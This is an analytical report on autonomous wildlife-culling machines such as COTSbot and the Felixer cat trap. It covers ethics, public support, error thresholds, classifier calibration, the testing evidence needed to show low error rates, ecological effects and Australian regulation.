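Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser, who use COTSbot as an example of an ecobot, ask whether putting a robot in an ecosystem amounts to tampering with nature, and what could justify it. They also ask whether the ecosystem might come to rely on the robot. If removing it would then do damage, its owners might have a duty to keep it running indefinitely. They compare this to a hospital trial in which a robot helps stroke patients, who may suffer when the trial ends and they lose the robot.

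Both worries also apply to divers. People have been killing starfish on the Great Barrier Reef for years, and a reef that needs culling will need it whether a diver or a robot does the injecting, with or without human confirmation. However, autonomy might make dependence more dangerous, because a whole fleet with the same software could fail on the same day, while crews on six vessels are unlikely to all fail at once.

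Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser's concerns about losing control bear more directly on confirmation. They expect some ecobots to gain abilities through machine learning until people have no part in the robots' decisions, and they warn that hackers could take over such systems. They mainly have in mind large hybrids of computers and living organisms, such as a lake whose chemistry a computer regulates. A starfish robot with fixed software is much easier to control, but a hacker who could change that software would have a machine that injects poison. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser are optimistic about environmental robots in general, but their paper is meant to start a debate and takes no position on when such robots are acceptable.

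Later research by the COTS Control Innovation Program identified a fish, the spangled emperor, as a potentially important predator of adult starfish. The program used models to predict that protecting such predators could make the reef more resilient over the next 10 to 25 years. This approach requires no software, but it will not stop an outbreak this year, so it would supplement culling, not replace it.

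### Starfish, cats and people

Most objections to a robot that culls starfish autonomously concern what else it might harm, such as coral, other animals or a passing diver. It would be hard to argue that a starfish is wronged because software rather than a person selected it. If the robot is accurate and culling helps the reef, the remaining objections are about dependence, hacking and tampering with nature.

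Cats can suffer, which is a strong reason to object to poisoning them, but this objection applies with or without a confirmation step, because a person's approval would not make the poison less painful. Confirmation does have a clear purpose wherever pets roam, since a person looking at a picture might notice a pet's collar.

Some objections apply only or mainly when the possible victims are people. Only people can surrender, so a machine's failure to recognise a surrender can lead to a wrong that has no equivalent in pest control. The demand that there be someone who deserves punishment is also far stronger when a machine kills a civilian than when it kills a wallaby. Devitt mentions, but does not examine, the argument that death by an autonomous weapon violates human dignity. If that argument is sound, it applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

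### Public attitudes

Australians' views on killing starfish are better documented than their views on letting robots do it. The COTS Control Innovation Program paid for 47 interviews and a survey of more than 1,000 people, and describes public support for starfish control as "widespread but tentative".

Lockie, Bartelet and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying public support for culling crown-of-thorns starfish (Acanthaster spp.)*, looked at which beliefs go with support. They report odds ratios, which show how much the odds of support rise as a belief gets stronger:

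| Belief or attitude | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Culling is socially, environmentally and ethically responsible | 1.57 |
| The risks of culling are manageable | 1.46 |
| The reef matters to me personally | 1.33 |
| Science can deliver solutions | 1.30 |
| The reef is in good hands | 1.26 |
| The starfish threaten the reef | 1.25 |

If these ratios are for a typical difference between respondents (one standard deviation), a person with an even chance of supporting the cull would have a 61% chance if they believed that much more strongly that it is responsible. Seeing the starfish as more threatening by the same amount would raise the chance only to 56%. These are correlations, and people who already support culling may be more inclined to call it responsible. Still, the results suggest that an agency that wants to use autonomous robots would gain more support by showing that it can manage the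 risks than by stressing the damage the starfish do.

People who support culling may not support robots that cull without approval, especially after a visible mistake. In a 2018 chapter, Devitt argues that people lose trust in a machine after a single error they would forgive in a person. The chapter's examples include a Google image-recognition program that generally performed well but identified a pattern of wavy lines as a starfish.

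## How low the error rate must be and how much testing can show it

No test can prove that a machine will never kill the wrong animal, so its owners have to decide what rate of wrong kills they would accept and then collect enough evidence that the machine's rate is lower.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that a correct kill is worth B, that a wrong one costs C, and that the thing in front of the machine is a real target with probability p. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile only if the gain is larger:

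pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(B + C)

If a wrong kill is as bad as a correct one is good, the machine should act whenever the object is more likely than not to be a valid target. If a wrong kill is 50 times as bad, the probability must be above 50/51, or about 98%.

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to work out when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a factor for how heavily the person deciding weighs harm against benefit, which field trials cannot measure. A ranger who thinks killing a pet cat is ten times as bad as killing a feral one is good would set the threshold at 91%. The pet's owner might put the ratio at 1,000, which would raise the threshold to 99.9%.

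B is the benefit of acting over holding back, so it shrinks if the machine will get another chance. Suppose a trap that spares a cat tonight has an 80% chance of killing it later. Acting now then gains only a fifth of the value of killing the cat, and a threshold of 98% rises to 99.6%.

The harm from an error also depends on what the non-target might be. Suppose a trap calculates a 97% chance that an animal is a cat. If the other 3% is the chance that it is a rabbit, which is also a pest in Australia, the trap can spray. If it is the chance that the animal is a threatened bilby, and killing a bilby is 50 times as bad as killing a cat is good, the expected harm is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 and the expected benefit is 0.97, so the trap should not spray.

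Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has two thresholds because a doctor can also order a test, just as a machine can ask a person. If asking reduces the gain by k and the person is always right, the expected gain from asking is pB − k. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above k/B, and better than acting alone when p is below 1 − k/C. With B = 1, C = 50 and k = 0.1, the machine should ask whenever p is between 10% and 99.8%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range, but a machine should still rarely act alone when k is small.

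New Zealand trappers have to choose such numbers. To protect the kea, a native parrot, the conservation group Southern Lakes Sanctuary uses traps that arm only when the software identifies a possum or rodent with 80% confidence, according to RNZ's *Predator trapping using AI*. By the formula, 80% would be right if killing a kea were only four times as bad as killing a possum is good. The comparison is a little unfair, since the animal must still set off the armed trap. RNZ (2024) reported that trappers in another pilot, in Otago, were still working out what value to use when about 100 traps were in place.

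### Why rare targets are the hardest case

Suppose that QUT's undefined figure of 99.4% for RangerBot is recall, and that the robot's false-positive rate is 0.6%. The table shows what would happen if the robot met 100,000 objects:

| Share that are targets | Correct kills | Wrong kills | Precision | Highest acceptable false-positive rate if C = 50B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,940 | 540 | 95% | 1 in 450 |
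| 1 in 100 | 994 | 594 | 63% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 599 | 14% | 1 in 50,000 |

As with the invented cat trap, precision falls as targets become rare. The robot kills one non-target for every 18 starfish in the first row and six non-targets for every starfish in the last, so it becomes less worthwhile as the cull succeeds.

The last column gives the error rate at which the harm would cancel out the benefit. If π is the share of targets and r is recall, the false-positive rate f must satisfy:

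f < r × π/(1 − π) × B/C

At 0.6%, the robot fails this test even when one object in ten is a starfish.

However, killing the last few animals may be worth far more than killing the first. Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* describes AI traps on Waiheke Island, where the remaining stoats have learned to walk past ordinary box traps. If those stoats can repopulate the island, killing one could be worth 50 times as much as killing a stoat in a large population. B would then equal C, and the acceptable error rate with one target in 1,000 would return to about 1 in 1,000. This argument works only if eradication is realistic.

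### Calibrating the machine's confidence

The threshold applies to the real probability of a target, but the machine has only its own score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that the software correctly identifies about 80 of every 100 pictures it scores at 80%. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2024), in *Being confident in confidence scores*, note that little was known about the calibration of camera-trap software. Neural networks are often overconfident, and *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification* concludes that they need recalibrating before anyone uses them for real decisions.

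The usual correction is temperature scaling. The software gives each species i a raw score z, and turns the raw scores into confidences with this formula:

confidence in species i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Developers choose the temperature T that makes the confidences fit a set of pictures with known answers. Suppose a picture has a raw score of 4 for "cat" and 0 for the only alternative. With T = 1, the confidence in "cat" is 98.2%, so a machine with a threshold of 98% would act. With T = 2, the confidence is 88%, so the machine would not act, although the software still picks "cat".

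A correction that brings software's confidence closer to its accuracy in one place can widen the gap in another. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, collected 12,642 pictures of animals from three regions of Japan, about three-quarters of them in infrared at night. They tested image-recognition software on each region after training it on the other two. A correction called temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.7 to 2.1 percentage points in Mie and from 6.9 to 3.1 in Shizuoka. In Wakayama, where the software was least accurate, the gap grew from 8.8 to 14.7 points.

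In Wakayama, the software also mislabelled some hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer with a confidence of about 97% to 99%. A machine that culled deer at a confidence threshold of 98% would have shot some of these animals.

Calibration depends on the base rate, so it can fail even if the animals look exactly the same. Suppose a score of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, is correct where one animal in ten is a target. Where one in 1,000 is a target, the odds are 111 times lower, and the same picture has only a 31% chance of showing a target. Operators therefore need to recalibrate as the pest declines, when they have few new pictures of it. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) lists rare species and changed conditions among the difficulties for software that recognises birds by their calls.

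### What abstention costs and what it can guarantee

A higher threshold makes the machine abstain more often, so it fires at fewer non-targets but misses more targets. The cat traps in the Strzelecki Desert give a rough idea of this tradeoff. Switching from conservative to standard mode raised the share of passing cats that the traps fired at by about 20 percentage points, and the share of kangaroos by about 1.8. Roughly as many kangaroos as cats walked past, so standard mode would fire at about 11 extra cats for each extra kangaroo. Standard mode is better if firing at a kangaroo is less than 11 times as bad as firing at a cat is good. The traps fired at only nine kangaroos in all, so the true ratio could easily be half or double this estimate.

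Abstention improves accuracy, but the result depends on the place. Inoshita and colleagues let the software answer only when it was most confident:

| Share of pictures answered | Correct in Mie | Correct in Wakayama |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 59% |
| 90% | 89% | 63% |
| 70% | 95% | 72% |
| 50% | 99% | 82% |

The paper recommends sending the other half to an expert, which is sensible for a survey. But a machine that killed based on the answers it did not send to an expert would still be wrong nearly one time in five in Wakayama.

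The software should also abstain when it is shown a species it was not trained on. In Mie, its confidence was lower for an unknown species than for a known one in 96% of comparisons. The figure was 66% in Wakayama, and chance alone would give 50%.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) explains that SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, gives a genus or family instead of no answer when its confidence in a species is low. "Deer family" is a useful entry in a survey, but a machine allowed to kill only one species of deer must abstain when it gets that label.

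Conformal prediction goes further and offers a statistical guarantee. One simple version works like this:

1. Developers take pictures with known answers that the software has not trained on, and note the score it gives the correct species in each.
2. They find the cut-off that 95% of those scores reach.
3. For each new picture, the software lists every species whose score reaches the cut-off.
4. The machine acts only if the target is the sole species on the list.

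The list includes the right species at least 95% of the time on average, no matter how poor the software is. Poor software produces long lists, so the machine rarely acts.

The guarantee covers only the average over all pictures, so the software could mistake every quoll for a cat and still meet it, as long as quolls appear in less than 5% of pictures. A 5% limit is also far too loose when targets are rare, but guaranteeing at most 1 error in 50,000 would take about 50,000 calibration pictures.

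It also assumes that the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones. For cases where they do not, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) presents a method that uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting to estimate how far the true coverage may fall short of the promised figure. One test used camera-trap pictures, with different cameras for calibration and testing. That is a realistic test for a trap that moves, but an estimate of the shortfall is weaker than the original guarantee.

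### Detectors for surveys and detectors for killing

Developers tune most wildlife software to help people find animals. *Don't discard that pangolin* (Downey, 2023) gives an example with 200 other videos for each video of a pangolin. Software can often remove 80% of the unwanted videos while losing only 10–20% of the wanted ones. About 40 unwanted videos then remain for each pangolin video, a precision of about 2%. This filtering saves an ecologist hours of watching, but 2% precision would be far too low for a machine that killed whatever it detected.

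The best-known public test for starfish software favours recall too. *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (Liu, Kusy and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 35,000 underwater pictures from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team fixed cameras to the boards that surveyors hold during manta tows. Experts then used detection software to help them draw a box around every starfish.

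The dataset was the basis of a public competition, which ranked entries by their F2 score. If TP is the number of starfish found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms, the score is:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

A missed starfish therefore counts as much as four false alarms. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because surveyors want to find every visible starfish. A predicted box counts as a find only if it overlaps the experts' box enough, and the competition averaged the score over several overlap thresholds.

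A robot that injects starfish needs almost the opposite weighting. Imagine two detectors on a reef with 100 starfish, where a wrong injection is 50 times as bad as a correct one is good:

| | Survey detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Starfish found | 95 | 60 |
| False alarms | 60 | 1 |
| F2 score | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Net value if every detection led to an injection | −2,905B | +10B |

The survey detector would easily win the competition but would do great harm if it controlled a syringe. Developers can reduce the software's false detections by raising its threshold, but a high F2 score does not show how many starfish it would still find at that setting. Anyone who reuses survey software for killing has to test it again at the threshold the machine will use.

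### How many clean encounters a test needs

If a machine wrongly selects a non-target with probability p, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the rule of three:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and credits it to Hanley. The rule works well when n is above 30.

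The result is called the 95% upper limit. If the true error rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. For the 1,024 clean passes in the South Australian paddock trial, the limit is about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean encounters, and showing that it is below 1 in 50,000, the rate needed in the last row of the starfish example, requires 150,000.

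The limits for individual species are much weaker. Moseby and colleagues recorded 165 passes by bettongs, which gives a limit of 1.8%, and 16 by rabbits, which gives 17%. Only one bilby walked past a trap. A single pass without an error is compatible with an error rate of up to 95%, so the trial provided almost no evidence that bilbies were safe.

The same arithmetic suggests that Australia's two-week minimum for photo-only tests may be too short. It would take about 600 clean passes to show that a trap meets the national error limit of 0.5%, but in the paddock trial each trap photographed about 18 non-targets per fortnight. Eighteen clean passes show only that the error rate is likely to be below 15%. A trap that wrongly selected one non-target in 20 would still have a 40% chance of making no mistakes in 18 passes. A two-week test can reveal a serious fault, such as a rock in front of a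 sensor, but managers need to pool results from many traps to show that the error rate is low.

A machine also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a mistake. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. One mistake raises the number of encounters required from about 30,000 to about 47,000. At the encounter rate in the paddock, 20 traps would need more than three years to record 30,000 non-targets.

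The upper limit suits a regulator who wants strong evidence of safety, but it overstates the expected harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in later decisions out of caution may backfire. For example, a land manager who assumes the worst about a trap might keep using bait that kills more wildlife.

The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with what people already knew. If every error rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 1,024 clean passes is 1 in 1,026, about a third of the upper limit. Another common starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives half that. The paper therefore recommends starting from real information, such as the record of similar devices. That is reasonable when the information comes from a comparable trial, but a manufacturer could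 use an optimistic starting assumption to make a small test look convincing.

### Repeated looks at the same animals

The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent, and ten passes by the same animal may not be. If the animal's shape or gait does not cause an error the first time, it probably won't the second time either. In the paddock trial, most of the bird passes came from a few birds that kept standing in front of two traps.

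Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size. If each animal appears m times, and ρ is the correlation between the machine's errors on the same animal, then:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

NZ Auto Traps, a New Zealand company, has put its traps in kea enclosures. It told RNZ (2025) that a couple of thousand pictures had all scored 0% for a target species. If the 2,000 pictures were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.15%. If they showed 20 birds 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.1 between pictures of the same bird, the effective sample would be about 180 and the limit 1.6%. If each bird always got the same result, the effective sample would be 20 and the limit 14%.

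The trap on Waiheke has a similar problem. It must identify a target three times before it triggers, usually with at least 95% confidence. If a non-target had a 5% chance of passing each check and the checks were independent, it would pass all three once in 8,000 encounters. But the trap could easily make the same error on three pictures of one animal taken moments apart in the same light.

Cameras and sites cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) tested several programs on 20,212 British wildlife pictures from a volunteer project. One program, made for European wildlife in general, named the exact species in 56.5% of them. To estimate the uncertainty, Fergus repeatedly drew random samples from the data. The plausible range was 55% to 58% when whole sequences of pictures were sampled, but 40% to 72% when volunteers were sampled, each with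 all their pictures. The second range is the relevant one for predicting how the program will do in a new volunteer's garden.

### New places and new software

Camera-trap software learns the background as well as the animals, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026). A fixed camera photographs the same scene thousands of times, so the software can learn that a certain tree stump usually goes with a fox, and its accuracy drops when somebody moves the camera. Fergus cites an earlier study of Canadian parks in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training sites to 68.7% at new ones. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* reports 96.8% accuracy on pictures like those in training, and between 36% and 91% on other datasets.

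Better software has reduced this drop but not removed it. Inoshita and colleagues tested four models, and all of them did worst in Wakayama. The best reached 80% there, compared with 98% in Mie and 96% in Shizuoka. The CSIRO starfish pictures all come from one reef on one day, so even a perfect score on them would be little evidence of how well the software would do on a different reef in murkier water.

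Fergus also found a failure that would be serious in a trap. In Britain, the red squirrel is a protected native species and the grey squirrel is an invasive one. The software Fergus trained for British wildlife distinguished them almost perfectly at its training sites, with an F1 score of 0.99 for each. The pictures from other sites included only three of red squirrels, and the software labelled all three as grey.

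The three pictures came from one sequence and probably show a single squirrel, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But they do show that a score of 0.99 at familiar sites doesn't guarantee accuracy on a rare species elsewhere. Fergus recommends that a device act only when it is highly confident of a target, and that its owners first test it on local pictures of the species it must spare.

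It also helps to count sites as well as animals. If a trap works without a mistake at ten randomly chosen sites, then by the same calculation as for animals, it could still fail at up to 26% of sites, even if thousands of animals walked past it at those ten.

New software raises the same problem, even when it is more accurate overall. When Fergus moved to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.6%, and the number of roe deer misclassified as fallow deer fell from 407 to 126. But the number misclassified as muntjac, an invasive deer, rose from 42 to 203. After the upgrade, a machine that culled muntjac would have been almost five times as likely to shoot a roe deer.

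Testers need not start over after an upgrade. They can run the new software on stored pictures from earlier trials and count its mistakes, as long as the developers have not trained or tuned it on those pictures. Such overlaps are easy to miss. Fergus found that 1,039 of the 21,640 pictures first chosen for the test were also in the training archive, and removed them along with the rest of their sequences. Stored pictures are much less useful if the upgrade includes a new camera or sensor, which needs its own field trial. Operators can add to the evidence after release by checking a sample of what the machine does, but by then its mistakes will kill animals.

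## Ecological harm from correct and mistaken kills

A killing machine can damage an ecosystem by killing the wrong animals, or by killing so many of its intended targets that other species decline or multiply.

### Why a small error rate can threaten a rare species

An error rate describes encounters, but a population depends on how many of its members die. An animal that lives near a trap may walk past it many times a year. If the trap's false-positive rate is f and every hit kills, the chance that the animal dies within n independent passes is:

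1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-positive rate | 10 passes a year | 50 passes | 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |

The first row uses the highest rate that Australian guidance allows in a photo-only test. Rabbits could recover from a yearly loss of 22% within months. A species whose population can grow by at most 3% a year would decline at every level of exposure in the first row, and at 200 passes in the second.

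These figures overstate the harm, because some victims survive the poison and a trap tends to misfire on the same few animals. Animals that live far from any trap are also safe, and their young can replace those killed. A very small population has no such reserve. The traps in the Strzelecki Desert fired at one bilby in thirty months. Losing one bilby would hardly matter to a population of thousands, but in a colony of 20 it could be the only breeding male.

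Identical machines add to the danger even if their average error rate is no higher. Suppose a threatened animal lives at 100 sites, each with one trap, and any trap design has a 1% chance of a fault that wipes out the animals around it. With 100 different designs, about one site would lose its animals, and animals from neighbouring sites could recolonise it. With 100 copies of one design, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that the species disappears. The expected loss is one site in both cases, but the risk of extinction is negligible with different designs. However, a single software update can repair all the copies if somebody notices the fault in time.

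### Poison after the kill

A cat killed by the gel leaves a poisoned carcass, but a scavenger cannot swallow more 1080 from it than the trap sprayed, even if it eats the fur. A typical adult Tasmanian devil would survive the dose from one cartridge, but a young one might not. Dogs are much more sensitive, and a single carcass could kill one.

The vinegar or ox bile that divers inject into starfish is less worrying. The Great Barrier Reef programme killed 64,879 starfish across 13,210 hectares of reef in 2025–26. At COTSbot's dose of 10 ml per starfish, that would have required about 650 litres, or about 50 ml per hectare.

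When threatened, the starfish release a toxic slime that can harm nearby marine life, according to Smithsonian magazine's *These Hungry Starfish Are Spiraling Out of Control in Australia*. A severed arm that keeps part of the central body can also grow into a new starfish, so a robot that tore starfish apart could add to the outbreak.

### A predator that belongs on the reef

Cats were introduced to Australia, and conservationists would like to remove all feral cats from the bush. But the crown-of-thorns starfish is native to the Great Barrier Reef. A case study from the International Coral Reef Initiative, ICRI (2024), gives its natural density as 6 to 20 per square kilometre. At low densities, the starfish can help keep a reef diverse by eating fast-growing corals, which leaves room for slower ones.

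University of Sydney researchers Foo, Clements and colleagues (2026) examined part of this idea in *The Fate of Coral Feeding Scars Following Predation by Individual Crown‐of‐Thorns Seastars*. They studied 260 feeding scars from May 2023 at One Tree Reef, in the south of the Great Barrier Reef, where starfish and coral have lived together for decades. Living coral still surrounded 188 of the scars (72%). Press accounts such as UA.News' *Starfish may support coral diversity* give the figure as nearly 75%.

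The starfish seem to eat a fairly constant amount at each meal, about 95 square centimetres on average, and then move on. Large colonies therefore tend to survive, while small ones often die. Only a fringe of a surviving colony may be left, since the starfish typically ate more than 60% of a colony.

The team also followed 71 scars for up to 22 weeks. Living tissue remained at 46 of them, and at about 12 of those (26%, or about one in six of all the scars) it had begun to regrow over the scar. The team may have missed some regrowth because it photographed only 37 of the 71 scars again in week 22. The regrowth was mainly in the slower-growing *Montipora* and *Porites*, and none was in *Acropora*, a fast-growing coral that the starfish prefer.

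This pattern fits the theory that a few starfish stop fast-growing corals from taking over. But Foo and colleagues did not measure whether coral diversity rose, and they had no similar reef without starfish for comparison. Given which corals regrew, it is reasonable to infer that the starfish benefit diversity, but nobody has yet tested this at One Tree.

"Low density" also covers a wide range. The two study sites had about 8 and 18 starfish per hectare, dozens of times ICRI's figure for natural density. Some researchers would call 18 per hectare an outbreak. A robot programmed to reduce the starfish to three per hectare, a common benchmark, would kill five of every six at the denser site, where the coral has survived alongside them for decades.

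### When divers stop culling

Until 2018, control crews tried to cull as close to zero as they could. Since then they have aimed for a balance between coral growth and what the starfish eat:

starfish a hectare can support = coral growth per hectare per year ÷ coral eaten per starfish per year

Smithsonian magazine reports that an adult crown-of-thorns starfish eats about 10 square metres of coral a year. A hectare with 30% coral cover has 3,000 square metres of coral, so ten starfish would eat about 3.3% of it annually, and the coral would not shrink if it grew by at least that much. *Relative efficacy of three approaches to mitigate Crown-of-Thorns Starfish outbreaks* found an average of 40 starfish per hectare at 52 sites when culling began there. At the same coral cover, 40 starfish would eat about 13% a year.

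Researchers disagree about the exact balance. *Large-scale interventions may delay decline of the Great Barrier Reef* uses four starfish per hectare where coral cover is very low, ten where it is 30%, and up to 28 where it is very high. In *Dynamic models to inform crown-of-thorns starfish (COTS) intervention strategies at the reef-scale*, Rogers, Plagányi and colleagues (2025) put the balance below ten per hectare for most of the coral growth rates they tested.

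Divers cannot count every starfish in a hectare, so they use the rate at which they find them. According to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown of thorns starfish control program*, they work in sites of about 10 hectares and aim for these limits:

| Average coral cover on the reef | Culling continues until the catch falls below |
|---|---|
| Under 40% | 0.04 starfish per minute, or one every 25 minutes |
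| Over 40% | 0.08 starfish per minute, or about one every 12 minutes |

These limits are a compromise. In Rogers and colleagues' model, stopping at 0.04 keeps fast-growing coral steady or lets it increase by up to 5% a year. Stopping at 0.08 can reduce it by up to 7% a year, and perhaps 15% where cover is barely 40%. Rogers and colleagues still consider the limits fit for purpose, because further dives at the same site would achieve little and crews could save more coral elsewhere. They suggest an extra limit of 0.06 for reefs with 40–60% cover.

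As starfish become rare at a site, each kill takes divers longer and costs more, so the crew moves on before killing the last ones. In 2025–26 the programme's divers averaged about 0.06 kills per minute, between the two limits. An unattended robot that cost little to run could keep searching until it had killed every starfish it could find.

Sometimes the aim might be to cull crown-of-thorns starfish to below about three per hectare, because eggs and sperm then meet much less often, which could stop an outbreak from spreading. In another model, from *Optimising crown-of-thorns starfish control effort on the Great Barrier Reef*, control worked best when crews killed every adult in the area where outbreaks usually begin. Whether a robot has killed too many starfish depends on whether its owners want to protect one reef's balance or prevent an outbreak on the next reef.

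### What a robot would need to measure

A robot that followed the divers' rule would need much more than a good starfish detector:

- **Coral cover.** One of the One Tree sites has 40% cover, exactly on the line between the two limits. A small measurement error there would double or halve the catch rate at which the robot stopped.
- **The combined catch.** The rule applies to a whole site, so robots working there would have to add up their kills and search time. One robot's own count could look low because another had just passed through.
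- **Its own ability to find starfish.** The limits assume that divers can find 82% of large starfish and 19% of small ones. If a robot found half as many as a diver would at the same density, it would stop far too early. A robot that searched better than a diver would kill too many.
- **The size of its victims.** A few large starfish and many small, hidden ones can give the same catch rate. University of Sydney's *Crown-of-thorns starfish thrive in degraded coral habitats* (2024) describes how the young live in coral rubble and emerge as the coral recovers, so a site that looks clear may not stay clear.
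- **Its false positives.** The lower limit is 2.4 starfish an hour. A robot that injected three other objects an hour and counted them as starfish would never get below the limit, so it would never stop.

Crews can calculate a catch rate only after a dive, so a robot cannot use the rule to decide whether to inject the starfish in front of it. Loading fewer doses and checking the count before sending the robot down again could help. If COTSbot searched as well as a diver, it would find about 19 starfish in eight hours at a site on the lower limit. With its full load of 200 doses, it could kill many more than that wherever starfish were still common.

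They would also have to choose sites carefully. When a surveyor towed behind a boat sees feeding scars but no starfish, the site is already below the limit about three times out of four, according to Fletcher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Decision Support*. A diver who goes there soon finds that there are few starfish, but a robot without a stopping rule would kill those few, which the reef could support.

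### How fishing may have released the starfish

The starfish may have multiplied because people removed its predators. On the Great Barrier Reef, starfish densities are 2.8 times as high on reefs open to fishing as on closed reefs. The fish that seem to keep starfish numbers down have 1.4 to 2.1 times as much biomass on the closed reefs.

The cause of crown-of-thorns starfish outbreaks is still in dispute. Meekan, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predator removals, trophic cascades and outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish on coral reefs* that the evidence comes from correlations between fishing and starfish numbers. They suggest that changes in how mid-sized predatory fish respond to threats may play a part, along with the loss of the fish themselves. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority lists floods that wash nutrients off the land as another cause. The nutrients can trigger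 algal blooms, which often precede a surge in starfish.

*Elevated predation on crown-of-thorns starfish in no-take marine reserves* (Doll, Tebbett and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case against fishing, because it reports more predation in reserves, as the theory predicts. A model described in the Australian Institute of Marine Science's *Protecting fish on the Great Barrier Reef helps prevent crown-of-thorn starfish outbreaks* (2025) suggests that without the fish protection introduced in 2004, up to four times as many reefs could have outbreaks by 2050. But a model has to assume how strongly fish limit starfish, so it cannot prove that they do.

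If fishing is to blame, catching large numbers of the intended fish was enough to cause the harm, which appeared years later in another species. Cat traps carry a similar risk because cats eat rabbits and rats, whose numbers could increase once the cats are gone.

### The harm from leaving the pest alone

Leaving a starfish outbreak uncontrolled can do much more harm than killing a few too many starfish. Fletcher and colleagues cite an estimate that starfish caused 42% of the coral loss on the Great Barrier Reef between 1985 and 2012. According to the COTS Control Innovation Program, an outbreak can destroy 90% of the live coral on a reef, and the reef may then take decades to recover.

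Culling starfish helps coral, though estimates of how much vary. *Protecting Great Barrier Reef resilience through effective management of crown-of-thorns starfish outbreaks* (Matthews, Williamson and colleagues) reports up to a sixfold drop in starfish and a 44% rise in coral cover in regions that received enough culling in time. Rogers and colleagues estimate a smaller benefit at the sites they modelled, where coral cover was typically about 7% higher than it would have been without culling. In simulations by the University of Queensland (2025), starfish control increased coral cover in about 85% of cases.

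Culling is not a substitute for dealing with other threats. In the 100-year model mentioned above, the reef lost coral even when crews killed every starfish.

At a site with 40 starfish per hectare, there is little danger of killing too many, and delay does significant harm to the coral. Near the stopping point, each further kill saves little coral, and the possible benefit of leaving a few starfish starts to matter.

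Leaving feral cats alive does great harm, because they kill an estimated 1.5 billion native mammals, birds, reptiles and frogs in Australia each year. Their population varies between about two and six million, so each cat kills several hundred animals a year on average. A trap that removes 100 cats could spare tens of thousands of native animals in a year, unless other cats move in.

The total number of animals saved does not justify every mistake, because the species that benefit may not be the ones the traps kill. Suppose cats kill 150 bettongs a year in a forest. If traps halve that number but kill ten bettongs a year by mistake, 65 fewer bettongs die each year. Adult kangaroos are too big for cats to kill, so they gain almost nothing to offset any mistaken kills. Gains and losses therefore have to be compared for each species, starting with the rare ones.

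### What a person approving each kill could have judged

| Question | Could someone approving a single kill answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a bilby or a cat? | Usually, from a clear picture |
| Is the starfish too deep in the coral to inject safely? | Often |
| Has the site reached its culling limit? | Only with coral cover and a running count from every machine |
| Are other copies making the same mistake? | Only with reports from other sites |
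| Will another species multiply? | No |
| Should anyone cull here at all? | No |

Someone looking at a picture might have saved the bilby in the Strzelecki Desert. A picture would not have shown when enough starfish had been killed, because a starfish that should be left alive looks the same as one that should be killed. Removing the confirmation step therefore gives up some protection against mistaken kills but very little against excessive ones. Whoever deploys the machine has to prevent excessive kills by limiting how many animals it may kill before someone surveys the site again.

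Replacing a diver with a machine loses more knowledge of the site than replacing someone who approves pictures from a boat, because a diver who has searched for 40 minutes and found one starfish already knows the site is nearly clear.

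## Permits, animal law and liability for unattended killing devices

Australia has no single law for machines that kill without human approval. Anyone who uses such a machine has to comply with older laws about poisons, marine parks, wildlife and cruelty. Legislators wrote most of these laws with baits, guns and divers in mind.

### How Australia approved the cat trap

The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA) decides which poisons companies may sell. It registered the "Felixer Cartridge (1080)" on 22 February 2023, according to APVMA's *Gazette* (2023). The cartridge holds a gel with 2.67 g of 1080 per litre, so an 8 mg dose takes up about 3 ml. The notice lists the product's purpose as "targeted and automated control of feral cats" and describes a trap that fires the gel automatically when it detects a target, so the regulator knew that nobody would approve each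 shot.

The registration covers the cartridge, but the risk to other animals depends mainly on the software that controls when it fires. The notice does not specify a software version. During the trial in the Strzelecki Desert, researchers installed 11 upgrades, any of which could have changed which animals the traps sprayed.

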